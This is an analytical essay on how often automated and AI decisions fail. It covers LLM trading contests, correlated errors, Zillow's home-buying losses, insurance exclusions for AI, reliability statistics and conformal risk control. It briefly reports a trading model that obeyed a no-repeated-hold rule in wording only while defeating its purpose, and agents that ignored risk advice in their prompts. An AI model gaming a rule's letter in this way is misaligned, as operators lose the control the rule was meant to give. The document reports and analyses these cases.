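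The cap on each market kept any single bet from ruining an account, and the largest loss on one settled position was $928. It didn't limit combined losses across positions. On February 11, xAI's Grok 4.20 lost 9% of its account in under six hours when several related bets went wrong together. The financial safeguards also didn't include a drawdown limit, and all six models' accounts kept losing value in the last three weeks.

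The trial included 2,916 trades and 700 settled positions, but between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were in weather markets, so it mostly tested six models on the same kind of forecast during the same two months. When the models could choose their own markets on another exchange, Polymarket, they lost an average of only 1.1% in four weeks, though one of them never traded. Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether the models chose better markets there or found better prices.

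Alpha Arena, a contest run by the start-up Nof1, allowed much more risk. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season, in which six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency futures and set their own stakes and borrowing. In one trade, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about $10,300 in its account and bought about $67,000 of bitcoin futures, with a stop-loss 1.5% below the price. It estimated the amount at risk at $997, which assumed that the stop-loss would work as planned. If it had failed, a sudden 15% fall could have cost about $10,000. Bitcoin rose instead, and the trade made about $1,800 before fees.

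The season ended on November 3, 2025. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while the other four lost between 42% and 59%. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts the largest loss, by OpenAI's GPT-5, at 63%. The six accounts together lost about 30%.

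Nof1 had warned against reading much into the ranking because the period was short, the sample was small and its prompt may have been biased. Qwen had consistently taken the largest positions and reported the most confidence, and a model that stakes more than its rivals is more likely to finish either first or last. Nof1 also told the models to link their stakes to their stated confidence, but found that this confidence seemed unrelated to how well they traded. Linking stakes to such confidence would lead to the wrong stake even if the model had a real edge, as with the poorly calibrated model in the discussion of stakes.

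In a later round, eight models traded American technology shares in four two-week contests, with $10,000 for each contest. A Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026) says that they lost about a third of the money overall and made a profit in only 6 of the 32 results. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025) quotes Nof1's founder as saying that Grok 4.20 made money in all four contests. The other seven models therefore made a profit in only 2 of their 28 results.

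Those 32 results are much weaker evidence than 32 independent trials would be, because the same models traded the same kind of shares in the same market conditions. Other trials have different gaps. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026), for example, covers 2,627 positions, but only 483 of them involved real orders. A blogger who follows 11 such contests told Bloomberg that most are too short and noisy for firm conclusions, and the typical model made a profit in only two of the 11. The results give no good reason to think that these models had an edge, though newer models may do better. A risk limit can't give a model an edge, and only determines how much money a firm loses before it finds out that the model has none.

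### Instructions and enforced limits

The largest of these trials used real money from the public. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the company that ran the trial, describes 3,505 agents that traded their users' ether, a cryptocurrency, for 21 days. Each agent could exchange approved tokens in its own account, or vault, but couldn't withdraw money, so a user could lose no more than the vault held. Software outside the model also limited the size of each trade, to anywhere from 5% to 100%, and how far the price could move against the agent during the trade.

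Even if perfectly enforced, these caps allowed large losses. Each exchange cost 2.3% in fees, so exchanging everything in a vault 30 times would halve its value even if prices never moved. Agents could act 12 to 15 times an hour, so with the cap at 100% this could take as little as two hours. A follow-up paper, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), reports that only 16.2% of the vaults finished in profit and that the median vault returned about half its money.

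The agents also had written guidance, which worked much less predictably than the enforced caps. In tests before the launch, the developers moved one sentence about fees from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first, and the share of decisions in which the model mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. Nof1 also instructed a test model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, not to choose "hold" more than three times in a row. The model followed the wording of the rule but not its purpose, inserting a different action and then going back to holding.

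*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) claims that in Prediction Arena, too, only the hard-coded limits held, and that the models often ignored the risk advice in their prompts. Zhang and colleagues describe both the limits and the advice but don't report how often the models followed the advice, so this claim needs better support.

The second paper by Barton and colleagues examines 6,400 positions that a newer group of agents closed in June and July 2026, mostly with simulated money. The agents borrowed to enlarge their positions, and the exchange liquidated (forcibly closed) a position when losses used up most of the deposit behind it. Liquidated positions were 3.2% of the total but accounted for 74% of gross losses. The simulator liquidated positions later than the real exchange would have.

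The developers tried to make the agents more careful by having them calculate how far the price could move before liquidation. The agents made this calculation in 45% of their decisions to open a position, and 5.8% of those positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the rest. The calculation didn't necessarily cause the losses, as the paper suggests that agents tended to make it when they were already planning an aggressive trade. But it clearly didn't restrain them, and the paper concludes that the fix has to be in the order-handling software.

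The median position was five times its deposit in both calm and turbulent markets, although prices moved 5.7 times as much in the most turbulent sixth of cases as in the calmest sixth. A limit that kept risk constant would be easy to write. If five times the deposit was reasonable in the calmest markets, the limit would have allowed only about 0.9 times in the most turbulent ones.

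## What if the errors are not independent?

The 52% model was almost certain to profit over 10,000 decisions because most of its wins and losses cancelled out. Fewer cancel if the errors are *correlated*, meaning they tend to occur together because they share a cause. The correlation r between two decisions is 0 if their results are unrelated and 1 if they always win or lose together.

Suppose each of n decisions has a standard deviation of σ and every pair has the same correlation r. The variance of the total (its standard deviation squared) then has two parts. Each decision contributes σ², and each of the n(n − 1) ways to choose a first decision and a different second one contributes rσ²:

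variance of the total = nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ² = nσ²[1 + (n − 1)r]

For independent decisions the square bracket equals 1. Dividing n by the bracket gives the *effective number of decisions*, the number of independent decisions that would give an equally reliable average:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

The table applies this to 10,000 decisions by the 52% model, assuming that the total follows a bell curve.

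| Correlation | Effective number of decisions | Chance of a net loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.003% |
| 0.001 | 909 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 35% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 45% |

A correlation of 0.01 between errors is enough to raise the chance of a net loss back to about one in three. More decisions barely help, because the effective number of independent decisions can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. At r = 0.01, a million decisions are equivalent to fewer than 100 independent ones.

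Modest changes in the model's hit rate between batches can produce a correlation of 0.01. Suppose each batch has 10,000 decisions, and market conditions make the hit rate 57% in half of all batches and 47% in the other half. The average is still 52%, and the correlation between any two decisions in a batch is 0.01. A firm that tests the model on one good batch will measure a hit rate very close to 57%, and it can't tell from those 10,000 results that the hit rate is lower in other batches.

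The same correlation can also come from a rare batch in which the model is almost always wrong. If the model is right 52.5% of the time in 99 batches out of 100 and only 2.3% of the time in the other, the average hit rate and the correlation are unchanged. The chance of a net loss is now only about 1%, but in the bad batch the firm loses about 95% of its stakes. A firm therefore needs to know what makes the model's errors coincide as well as how correlated they are.

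Correlation between errors doesn't change expected loss, so a comparison of expected losses won't reflect it. But it does affect how much to stake. With a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the total loss over 10,000 decisions is about ten times what it would be if the errors were independent, so the firm would have to cut its stakes to about a tenth to keep the same spread.

### One model behind many decisions

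If a hundred loan officers each misjudge some applicants, their mistakes partly cancel out. But when a bank replaces them with one program that undervalues freelance nurses' income, every branch will reject the same good customers. This is a *model monoculture*, in which many decisions depend on the same model.

A second model is useful as a check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two models are each wrong in 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both are wrong in 2.6% of cases, about ten times as often.

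Language models from different companies share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, using one set of test results for 349 models and another for 71. Agreement was substantial, and higher among more accurate models. Some of it has an obvious cause, as with two related Llama models that agreed 97% of the time when both were wrong. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 agreed 99.87% of the time, and the paper found no publicly stated connection between them. A firm that used one to check the other would have caught almost none of the errors on questions both got wrong.

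Part of the agreement may come from the tests. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will agree on the correct answer and both be marked wrong, which would also make accurate models look more correlated. But wrong answer keys can't easily explain all of the agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of the models it studied got wrong. Even if every model had been wrong on 80% of the questions, independent errors would have produced only about three such questions. On the 160, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer was spread fairly evenly between 23%, roughly what random guessing would produce, and 100%.

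A more recent test suggests that newer models have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would be right 95% of the time.

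At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper goes too far in concluding that no way of combining the models' answers could recover those right answers without an answer key, because it reports only a simple majority vote. A vote that gave more weight to confident models might do better. The result is still a strong reason not to treat agreement among models as independent confirmation.

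Dhar sees a similar danger in finance. He told Michael Sincere, in *My Interview with AI Expert, Author, and Professor Vasant Dhar*, that if everyone trusted the same AI and acted on the same signal, they would herd and shocks would be larger when something went wrong. He added that markets were "not even close" to that point. Herding is worse than an ordinary shared error because the trades move prices, as they do when many firms sell to stay within the same risk limit.

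### Changing conditions, adversaries and selective sellers

Errors can also coincide because of *drift*, a change in conditions that makes a model less accurate than it was when the firm tested it. A model trained on years of rising prices may overvalue everything once prices stop rising. Drift raises the average error rate, whereas a monoculture can bunch errors together without changing that rate.

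An adversary can do the same on purpose. Suppose a bank's fraud detector misses 2% of fraudulent payments. If thieves chose their methods at random, about 20 of every 1,000 attempts would succeed. But the 2% is an average over many methods, and a thief who tries a different one each time will find one that works after 50 attempts on average. The thief can then use it for the other 950, and nearly all of those will succeed until the bank notices.

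Errors can cluster even when nobody tries to exploit the model, if people can decline offers based on its estimates. Suppose a company's estimates of home values are right on average, with a standard deviation of 5%, and it offers 2% less than each estimate. If owners know exactly what their homes are worth and accept only offers at least that high, the company will buy about 34% of the homes and overpay for them by an average of 3.3%. Lowering the offers to 5% below each estimate doesn't solve the problem, because the company will still overpay by an average of 2.6% and will buy only 16% of the homes.

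Economists call this *adverse selection*. A model can be unbiased over all the homes it values but badly biased over the homes the company buys. The company can still hope to make money because real owners don't know exactly what their homes are worth, and some will accept less for a quick and certain sale.

### Zillow's home-buying programme

The American property website Zillow started buying homes directly from their owners in 2018 to repair and resell. To decide what to offer, it had to forecast prices three to six months ahead. On its November 2, 2021, earnings call, Zillow (2021) told investors that it had wanted to be a market maker, not to bet on house prices, and had aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even on the homes it sold.

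Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 but sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). Its filed accounts show that the value of its inventory rose from $491 million to $3.76 billion in the first nine months of the year, while borrowing under its credit facilities rose from $670 million to $2.67 billion.

In the second quarter, Zillow earned 5.76% on the homes it sold, before interest. By November it expected to lose 5% to 7% on fourth-quarter sales. It sold 8,353 homes that quarter at an average loss of $24,738, or 6.2% of revenue, according to its shareholder letter (Zillow, 2022). The result fell by about 12 percentage points in two quarters, while the target range was only 4 points wide.

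In its results announcement, Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for homes in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for. It also closed the programme and said it would cut about a quarter of its workforce. It expected further losses of $240 million to $265 million, but resale prices were better than it feared. Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report, puts write-downs for the whole year at $408 million and the net loss at $528 million. Zillow could absorb the loss because it had $3.2 billion in cash and investments at the end of September and a profitable advertising business.

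If errors on individual homes were independent, they couldn't explain a loss of this size. Zillow's annual report gives a median error of 7.26% for its public estimates of homes that aren't for sale. Its offers could differ from those estimates, but the figure gives a rough sense of how hard a single home is to value. If such errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 11%. Over 9,680 similarly priced homes, independent errors of that size would shift the average error by only about 0.1 percentage points.

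A forecast of the whole market's direction is different, because every home shares its error. If the model predicts that prices will rise by 1% a month and they stay flat, each home is worth about 4% less than predicted after four months. For 9,680 homes at $400,000 each, the loss is about $155 million, and buying more homes only increases it. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that "our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible" (Inman, 2021).

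### Competing explanations

Barton blamed unpredictable prices. He cited the pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market and then an unprecedented rise in prices. He argued that it would be naive to assume nothing similar would happen again. Zillow's swing from profit to loss supports him, since its forecasts had been wrong in both directions. Its losses were also smaller than it had forecast in November.

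But the market was not the only problem. *Zillow’s house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021), an article in *Fortune*, describes a Bank of America study of more than 300 homes that Zillow had bought and was trying to sell. The bank concluded that Zillow had overpaid so much in some cities that even a mild cooling of the market would hurt it. A sample of homes still for sale probably overstates the problem, because homes bought at good prices are likely to sell sooner. Still, the large differences between cities suggest that something besides a national change in prices contributed.

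Zillow may also have chosen to pay more. Value the Markets' *Zillow share price down 20% as Q3 results disappoint* cites a Bloomberg report that the company had adjusted its algorithms to make higher offers. If so, some of the overpayment was a business decision rather than a forecasting error. The company had a reason to want more homes. Its chief operating officer, Jeremy Wacksman, told Fortune (2022) that margins on buying and selling homes are so low that the business can be profitable only on a massive scale.

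Capacity problems made this worse. Zillow couldn't renovate and resell homes as fast as it bought them, so it held them longer and relied on longer-range forecasts. In October, before admitting that it had overpaid, Zillow stopped making new offers for the rest of the year and blamed a labour shortage, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021).

Adverse selection is plausible but harder to establish. Barton said only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow. They may have accepted because Zillow overvalued their homes, or because they cared more about a quick sale. Selection alone wouldn't explain the profit in the second quarter, though rapidly rising prices could have hidden its cost.

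RISMedia (2021) reported that rival home-buying companies said they would carry on. This suggests that the market didn't make the business impossible for everyone, though it doesn't show that the rivals were profitable. Most likely, a shared pricing error turned thousands of purchases into losses at once, and rapid buying and slow resale determined how many homes were exposed to it. An enforced cap on the total value of the company's inventory would have reduced the loss whichever cause mattered most.

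### When reviewers are too busy

Correlated errors strain human review when it is most needed. Independent errors reach reviewers at a fairly steady rate, so a firm can hire enough people for an average day. When a model drifts, many more cases need review at once.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, analyse this with a model in which software gives each case a risk score and then either decides it or sends it to a fixed team of reviewers. An error costs more to expect at higher scores, and more at any given score when the software has drifted. Chow's rule for referring cases treated the price of a referral as constant, but here each referral also delays every case behind it in the queue. The system should refer a case when

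expected cost of automating it ≥ reviewer's fee + cost of the extra delay

As the queue gets longer, delay costs more, so the software should decide some cases that it would have referred on a quiet day. When drift makes the software less reliable, it should refer more cases, provided that expected error costs rise by more than the value of keeping reviewers free. During a long period of drift, the queue grows while the model gets worse, so the firm has reasons both to reduce referrals and to increase them.

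No referral rule can also overcome a safety standard that requires more referrals, on average, than reviewers can handle. Suppose a firm handles 10 cases a minute and its reviewers can handle 4. To meet its safety standard, it must refer 2 cases a minute normally and 8 when the model has drifted. If drift occurs 20% of the time, the average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8, or 3.2 cases a minute, which the reviewers can manage. If drift occurs 40% of the time, the average rises to 4.4, which exceeds their capacity. The firm must then hire more reviewers, turn cases away, break its standard or let the queue grow without limit.

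Delays can be long even when reviewers can handle the average number of cases. In the same example, the queue grows by 4 cases a minute during drift, so a full day of drift adds 5,760 cases. Once conditions return to normal, the reviewers can clear 2 cases a minute from the backlog, so they need another two days to catch up. A fraud investigator who reaches a payment two days late may be unable to stop it.

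The capacity limit is Wang and Rachev's most reliable result because it depends only on comparing average arrivals with average capacity. Their simulation is less reliable because it sets total capacity at 7.5 cases a minute, although five reviewers handling 1.2 each can manage only 6. They also assume that reviewers never make mistakes and that the firm knows immediately when its model has drifted. Zillow, by contrast, learned how wrong a price was only months after paying it.

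### How insurers treat shared failures

Insurance relies on the same arithmetic as the 52% model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million loss in a year. It expects to pay $100 million a year, whether or not the losses are independent. If they are independent, $200 million will be enough in more than 99.8% of years. If all the companies use the same AI model and lose money only when it fails, the insurer will usually pay nothing, but in one year out of a hundred it will owe $10 billion.

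Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said, according to Tom's Hardware, that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million caused by one company's AI agent, but not a thousand simultaneous losses caused by a failure at a shared supplier. The insurer Chubb also warns in its guide for risk managers that AI errors repeat across transactions and that losses may become more correlated.

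Many insurers have responded by seeking permission to stop covering AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that applied to exclude it from policies in 2026. It cites a report in The Information that American state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the applicants, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The Decoder reported that WR Berkley proposed excluding any claim that results from using AI in any form.

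An approved exclusion lets an insurer remove AI coverage from a policy, and older policies generally still cover AI. Some insurers have chosen narrower terms. Chubb agreed to cover certain AI incidents but not events that could affect many customers at once, which excludes the correlated risk and keeps the risk an insurer can pool. Specialists such as CFC and Munich Re sell AI cover, though CSIS found that their limits reach only $25 million to $50 million per customer.

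Insurers are also retreating because they can't see which models their customers use or how well the customers control them, which CSIS considers the most fundamental problem. Better records and independent inspections could help with that, but they wouldn't stop thousands of customers from depending on the same model. CSIS proposes that the federal government share the cost of catastrophic correlated losses, as it does for nuclear accidents.

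### What diversification, monitoring and staged rollout can repair

Dividing decisions among several models reduces the risk of a net loss if the models' errors have different causes. Suppose a firm divides its 10,000 decisions equally among four models whose errors are independent of one another, while decisions by the same model still have a correlation of 0.01. The effective number of decisions rises from 99 to about 385, and the 52% model's chance of a net loss falls from 35% to 22%. If the correlation between different models' decisions is 0.005 instead of zero, the effective number is only about 158 and the chance of a loss is 31%.

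Using different brands of model is therefore not enough to make errors independent, as the shared errors of text-unicorn and Palmyra show. Spreading decisions across different places may not be enough either. Zillow bought homes in dozens of local markets, but the same pandemic and the same forecasting methods affected them all. A firm gets more from diversification if its models use different information, or if the results of its decisions depend on different events.

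Monitoring can limit the damage from drift if results arrive quickly. If the 52% model's hit rate drops to 48%, the gap between the old rate and the observed rate will typically reach two standard deviations after about 625 decisions, which is enough to justify a closer look. A program that makes 10,000 trades a day and receives each result within a minute will have 625 results in a small part of a day. A home buyer may wait months for the first result and keeps buying in the meantime.

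Even then, it may be unable to stop at once. When Zillow announced the closure, it held about 9,800 homes and had agreed to buy another 8,200, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures repeated by RISMedia. It still had about 10,000 at the end of December, despite selling 8,353 during the quarter. The time needed to stop a system therefore includes the time needed to complete commitments already made.

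In a staged rollout, a firm first gives a model a small share of decisions, then expands that share if the results are good. This is a cheap way to find software faults and other errors that would appear under any conditions. It can also reveal adverse selection, since owners can reject bad offers and accept generous ones from the first day. It is much less likely to reveal an attack that becomes worthwhile only once the system handles a lot of money.

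A firm can't learn from a short trial how its model will perform in conditions that don't occur during the trial, however many decisions the trial includes. It would learn more from the same number of decisions spread over a longer period. Zillow had been buying homes for more than three years, but at the end its purchases jumped from about 3,800 in the second quarter of 2021, by Value the Markets' count, to 9,680 in the third. Most of the homes from the second quarter would still have been unsold, or only just sold, when Zillow decided to buy so many more.

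## How much evidence shows that a costly error is rare?

System B, which errs once in a million decisions, would probably make its first 10,000 without a mistake even if it erred ten times as often. A clean record rules out high error rates but leaves a wide range of low ones possible, and when an error costs a million dollars, differences within that range greatly change the expected loss.

### The rule of three

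Suppose a system makes n independent decisions, each with the same chance p of an error. The chance that it gets all of them right is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

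If a model makes no errors in n decisions, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. The bound is about 3% after 100 decisions without an error and 0.03% after 10,000. If the true rate were higher than the bound, an error-free record of that length would occur less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

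To show that an error rate is below one in a million, a firm needs 3 million decisions without an error. If it sees one error, it needs about 4.7 million decisions in total. A system with an error rate of exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of making 3 million decisions without an error. To have a 90% chance, a system needs an error rate about 28 times lower.

If each error costs c, the upper bound on expected loss is 3c/n per decision. After system B's first 10,000 clean decisions, its owner can rule out only an expected loss above $300 per decision, although the true figure is $1. The number of clean decisions needed to bring the bound down to $1 is proportional to the cost per error. A firm needs 300 if an error costs $100 and 3 million if it costs $1 million. A model whose errors are cheap is therefore easier to trust, because the firm can afford the errors and can find out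 sooner whether they are rare enough.

The rule assumes that errors are independent. If 3 million error-free decisions were made in 3,000 batches, and the decisions in each batch succeed or fail together, the upper bound on the error rate is one in a thousand rather than one in a million.

### A billion hours without a failure

Engineers faced this problem when software began to control aircraft, trains and nuclear plants. A common requirement for critical systems in airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

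They asked what an observer should believe after watching software run for t₀ hours without a failure. If the observer knows nothing else about the software, they calculate that the chance of it running for another t hours without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. Software that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first see a billion failure-free hours, which is about 114,000 years.

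Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One copy would take 1.14 million years on average to fail. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years, and a single failure would still give a very poor estimate of the failure rate. They thought that test budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

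Developers also repair the faults they find, and they can use past failures to predict how reliable the repaired program will be. But faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later repair takes longer and improves reliability less. In Littlewood and Strigini's data on a command and control system, the average running time between failures reached 289 units after testing for 22 times that long, and 1,054 units after testing for 70 times that long. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for one experimental program and calculated that the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but that finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

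Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for a system that acts rarely but runs quickly. If it receives one input a month and a computer can test ten a second, the expected testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. Some automated decisions can also be tested much faster than they are made in practice. A lender could run a million old applications through a credit model overnight. But, as Butler and Finelli note, testers also have to determine whether each answer is right, which often takes much longer than producing it. The lender doesn't know whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, and its old applications were made under past economic conditions.

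Evidence from outside the test can help, but Littlewood and Strigini considered several kinds and found that none made up for what testing can't show. If a development method has produced ten sufficiently reliable programs out of ten, an observer with no other information should still give the next one a 1 in 12 chance of not being reliable enough. Running several independently written versions helps less than it seems to, because the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

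Extremely reliable software may still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a target of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But the telephone company could demonstrate that reliability only after many switches had been in use. For a new system, Littlewood and Strigini's most practical suggestion is to design its surroundings so that nobody needs to rely on it so heavily. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, a plant's designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, about 30,000 demands without a failure would support that figure, which is a feasible test.

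### Miles on the road

Driverless cars made the same arithmetic a public issue. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

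A real fleet will probably have some fatal crashes, and measuring their rate takes much longer. To estimate a fatality rate close to that of human drivers to within 20%, a developer would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. For injuries, about 4 million miles without one would be enough for the first test. Google's driverless cars had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't establish safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars, and that some uncertainty would remain whatever methods they used.

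In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one researcher objects that anyone who puts a car on the road knows more about it than its mileage. He thinks a better question is how much the driving adds to the confidence developers already had.

Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a system has no serious fault. Such a fault would cause a disaster once in 100,000 decisions on average. After 300,000 decisions without a disaster, the engineers should be about 99.4% sure, because a faulty system would have had only a 5% chance of such a record. But if the fault would cause a disaster only once in a million decisions, a faulty system would have had a 74% chance of the same record. The engineers' confidence should then rise only to 92.4%, nearly all of it still based on their original reasons for being 90% sure.

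Driverless taxis have since covered almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares the cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from Waymo's percentages and differences.

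| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The injury figure is precise because it is based on 183 crashes. Chance would normally move that count by no more than about 27 either way, so the reduction would stay between roughly 80% and 85%. Only three serious crashes occurred, but the benchmark is so much higher that the difference is still clear. The 95% confidence interval for the expected number of serious crashes runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be a reduction of about 85%.

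A record with no serious crashes can be weak evidence of safety if the distance driven is short. Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, so it lists a 100% reduction for both cities. For the 67.1 million miles it drove in Los Angeles, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.045 crashes per million miles, well below the human benchmark of 0.15. For the 8.6 million miles it drove in Atlanta, the upper bound is 0.35, which is above the benchmark of 0.22. An average human driver would have had about a 15% chance of driving that far in Atlanta without a serious crash.

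Deaths are harder still to assess. Waymo's comparison combines them with serious injuries. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271.3 million miles would bring about three deaths. A fleet with exactly that death rate would have a 5% chance of no deaths over that distance and a 21% chance of one or none. Waymo also advises against using national averages, which include motorways and country roads, whereas its benchmark covers the kinds of city streets where its cars operate. The figures therefore don't show how much the cars reduce deaths, although a large fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths too.

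Waymo has an interest in the result, but American regulators require it to report these crashes, it publishes the data, and its researchers have put the methods through peer review. The main limits are the driving conditions and software versions that the miles cover. Waymo says its cities have no appreciable snowfall, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also pointed to the cars' restriction to urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The total also combines miles driven over several years by successive versions of the software. The latest version has driven only some of those miles, and Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair can introduce a new fault.

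### Guaranteeing an average loss

*Conformal risk control* is a method for setting a model's level of caution so that its expected loss stays below a target. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, prove that it works for any model, however poor its probabilities are. Suppose a firm's software pays an invoice when its confidence is above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. The firm takes n past invoices with known answers and calculates what the software would have lost at each threshold. It then chooses the lowest threshold at which

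(total loss on the n invoices + B)/(n + 1) ≤ target

where B is the most that one decision can lose. The expected loss on the next invoice is then no higher than the target.

The proof treats the next invoice as one more member of the same group. If the invoices are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order is equally likely, the next one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. If the threshold is chosen from the whole group, the next invoice's expected loss is therefore the group's average loss. The firm doesn't know the next invoice's loss, so it adds the largest possible loss, B. This can only make the threshold more cautious.

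If the target is an average loss of at most $0.05 and the software made no errors on the past invoices, the condition becomes B/(n + 1) ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least 20B − 1.

| Most that one decision can lose | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| $1 | 19 |
| $100 | 1,999 |
| $1 million | 19,999,999 |

If the firm has fewer cases than it needs, the method uses its most cautious setting, which in this example sends every invoice to a person. Enforcing a $100 limit on each payment would reduce the number of cases needed from about 20 million to about 2,000. If nobody can put a limit on the loss, no number of cases is enough.

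The guarantee also covers only an average. With a worst loss of $1 million and a target of $0.05, the firm could lose $1 million once in 20 million decisions and still meet the target. The average is taken over the different sets of past cases that the firm might have used, so the expected loss with the set it did use could be above the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on software that marks growths in images of the gut, with a target of missing no more than 10% of the affected area. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the software missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many of the individual results were probably above 10%. To be 95% confident that its own expected loss was below $0.05, the firm would need about 60 million clean decisions by the rule of three.

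The basic method also requires that greater caution never increase the loss. This is true if the firm counts only wrong payments, but if it also counts the reviewer's fee, a higher threshold can increase the loss by sending more invoices to review. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B. Among other remedies, *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes replacing the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. That restores the guarantee but can make the system very cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead derives the guarantee from stability, which means roughly that adding one case barely affects the result. Neither approach helps if conditions change, for example if next month's invoices come from a new kind of fraudster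 and so are not exchangeable with last year's.

### Learning from near misses

A pass-or-fail test records a near failure and an easy success as the same result. Testers can learn more from the same number of cases if they can measure how close each one came to failure. With a language model, they can use its word probabilities to calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer, even when that answer is far too rare to appear in a test.

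*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones and colleagues, forecasts the risk of harmful behaviour when a model receives many more questions than its developers could test. For each test question, they estimate the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the question produces the harmful behaviour. They then extrapolate from the highest values using *extreme-value* statistics, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

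As a simplified example, suppose the most dangerous of 1,000 questions has a 1 in 10 million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 10,000 has a 1 in a million chance. If the chance keeps rising tenfold each time the number of questions does, the most dangerous of 100 million questions will have a 1 in 100 chance. The developer has good reason to expect some harmful answers after release, even though it has seen none so far.

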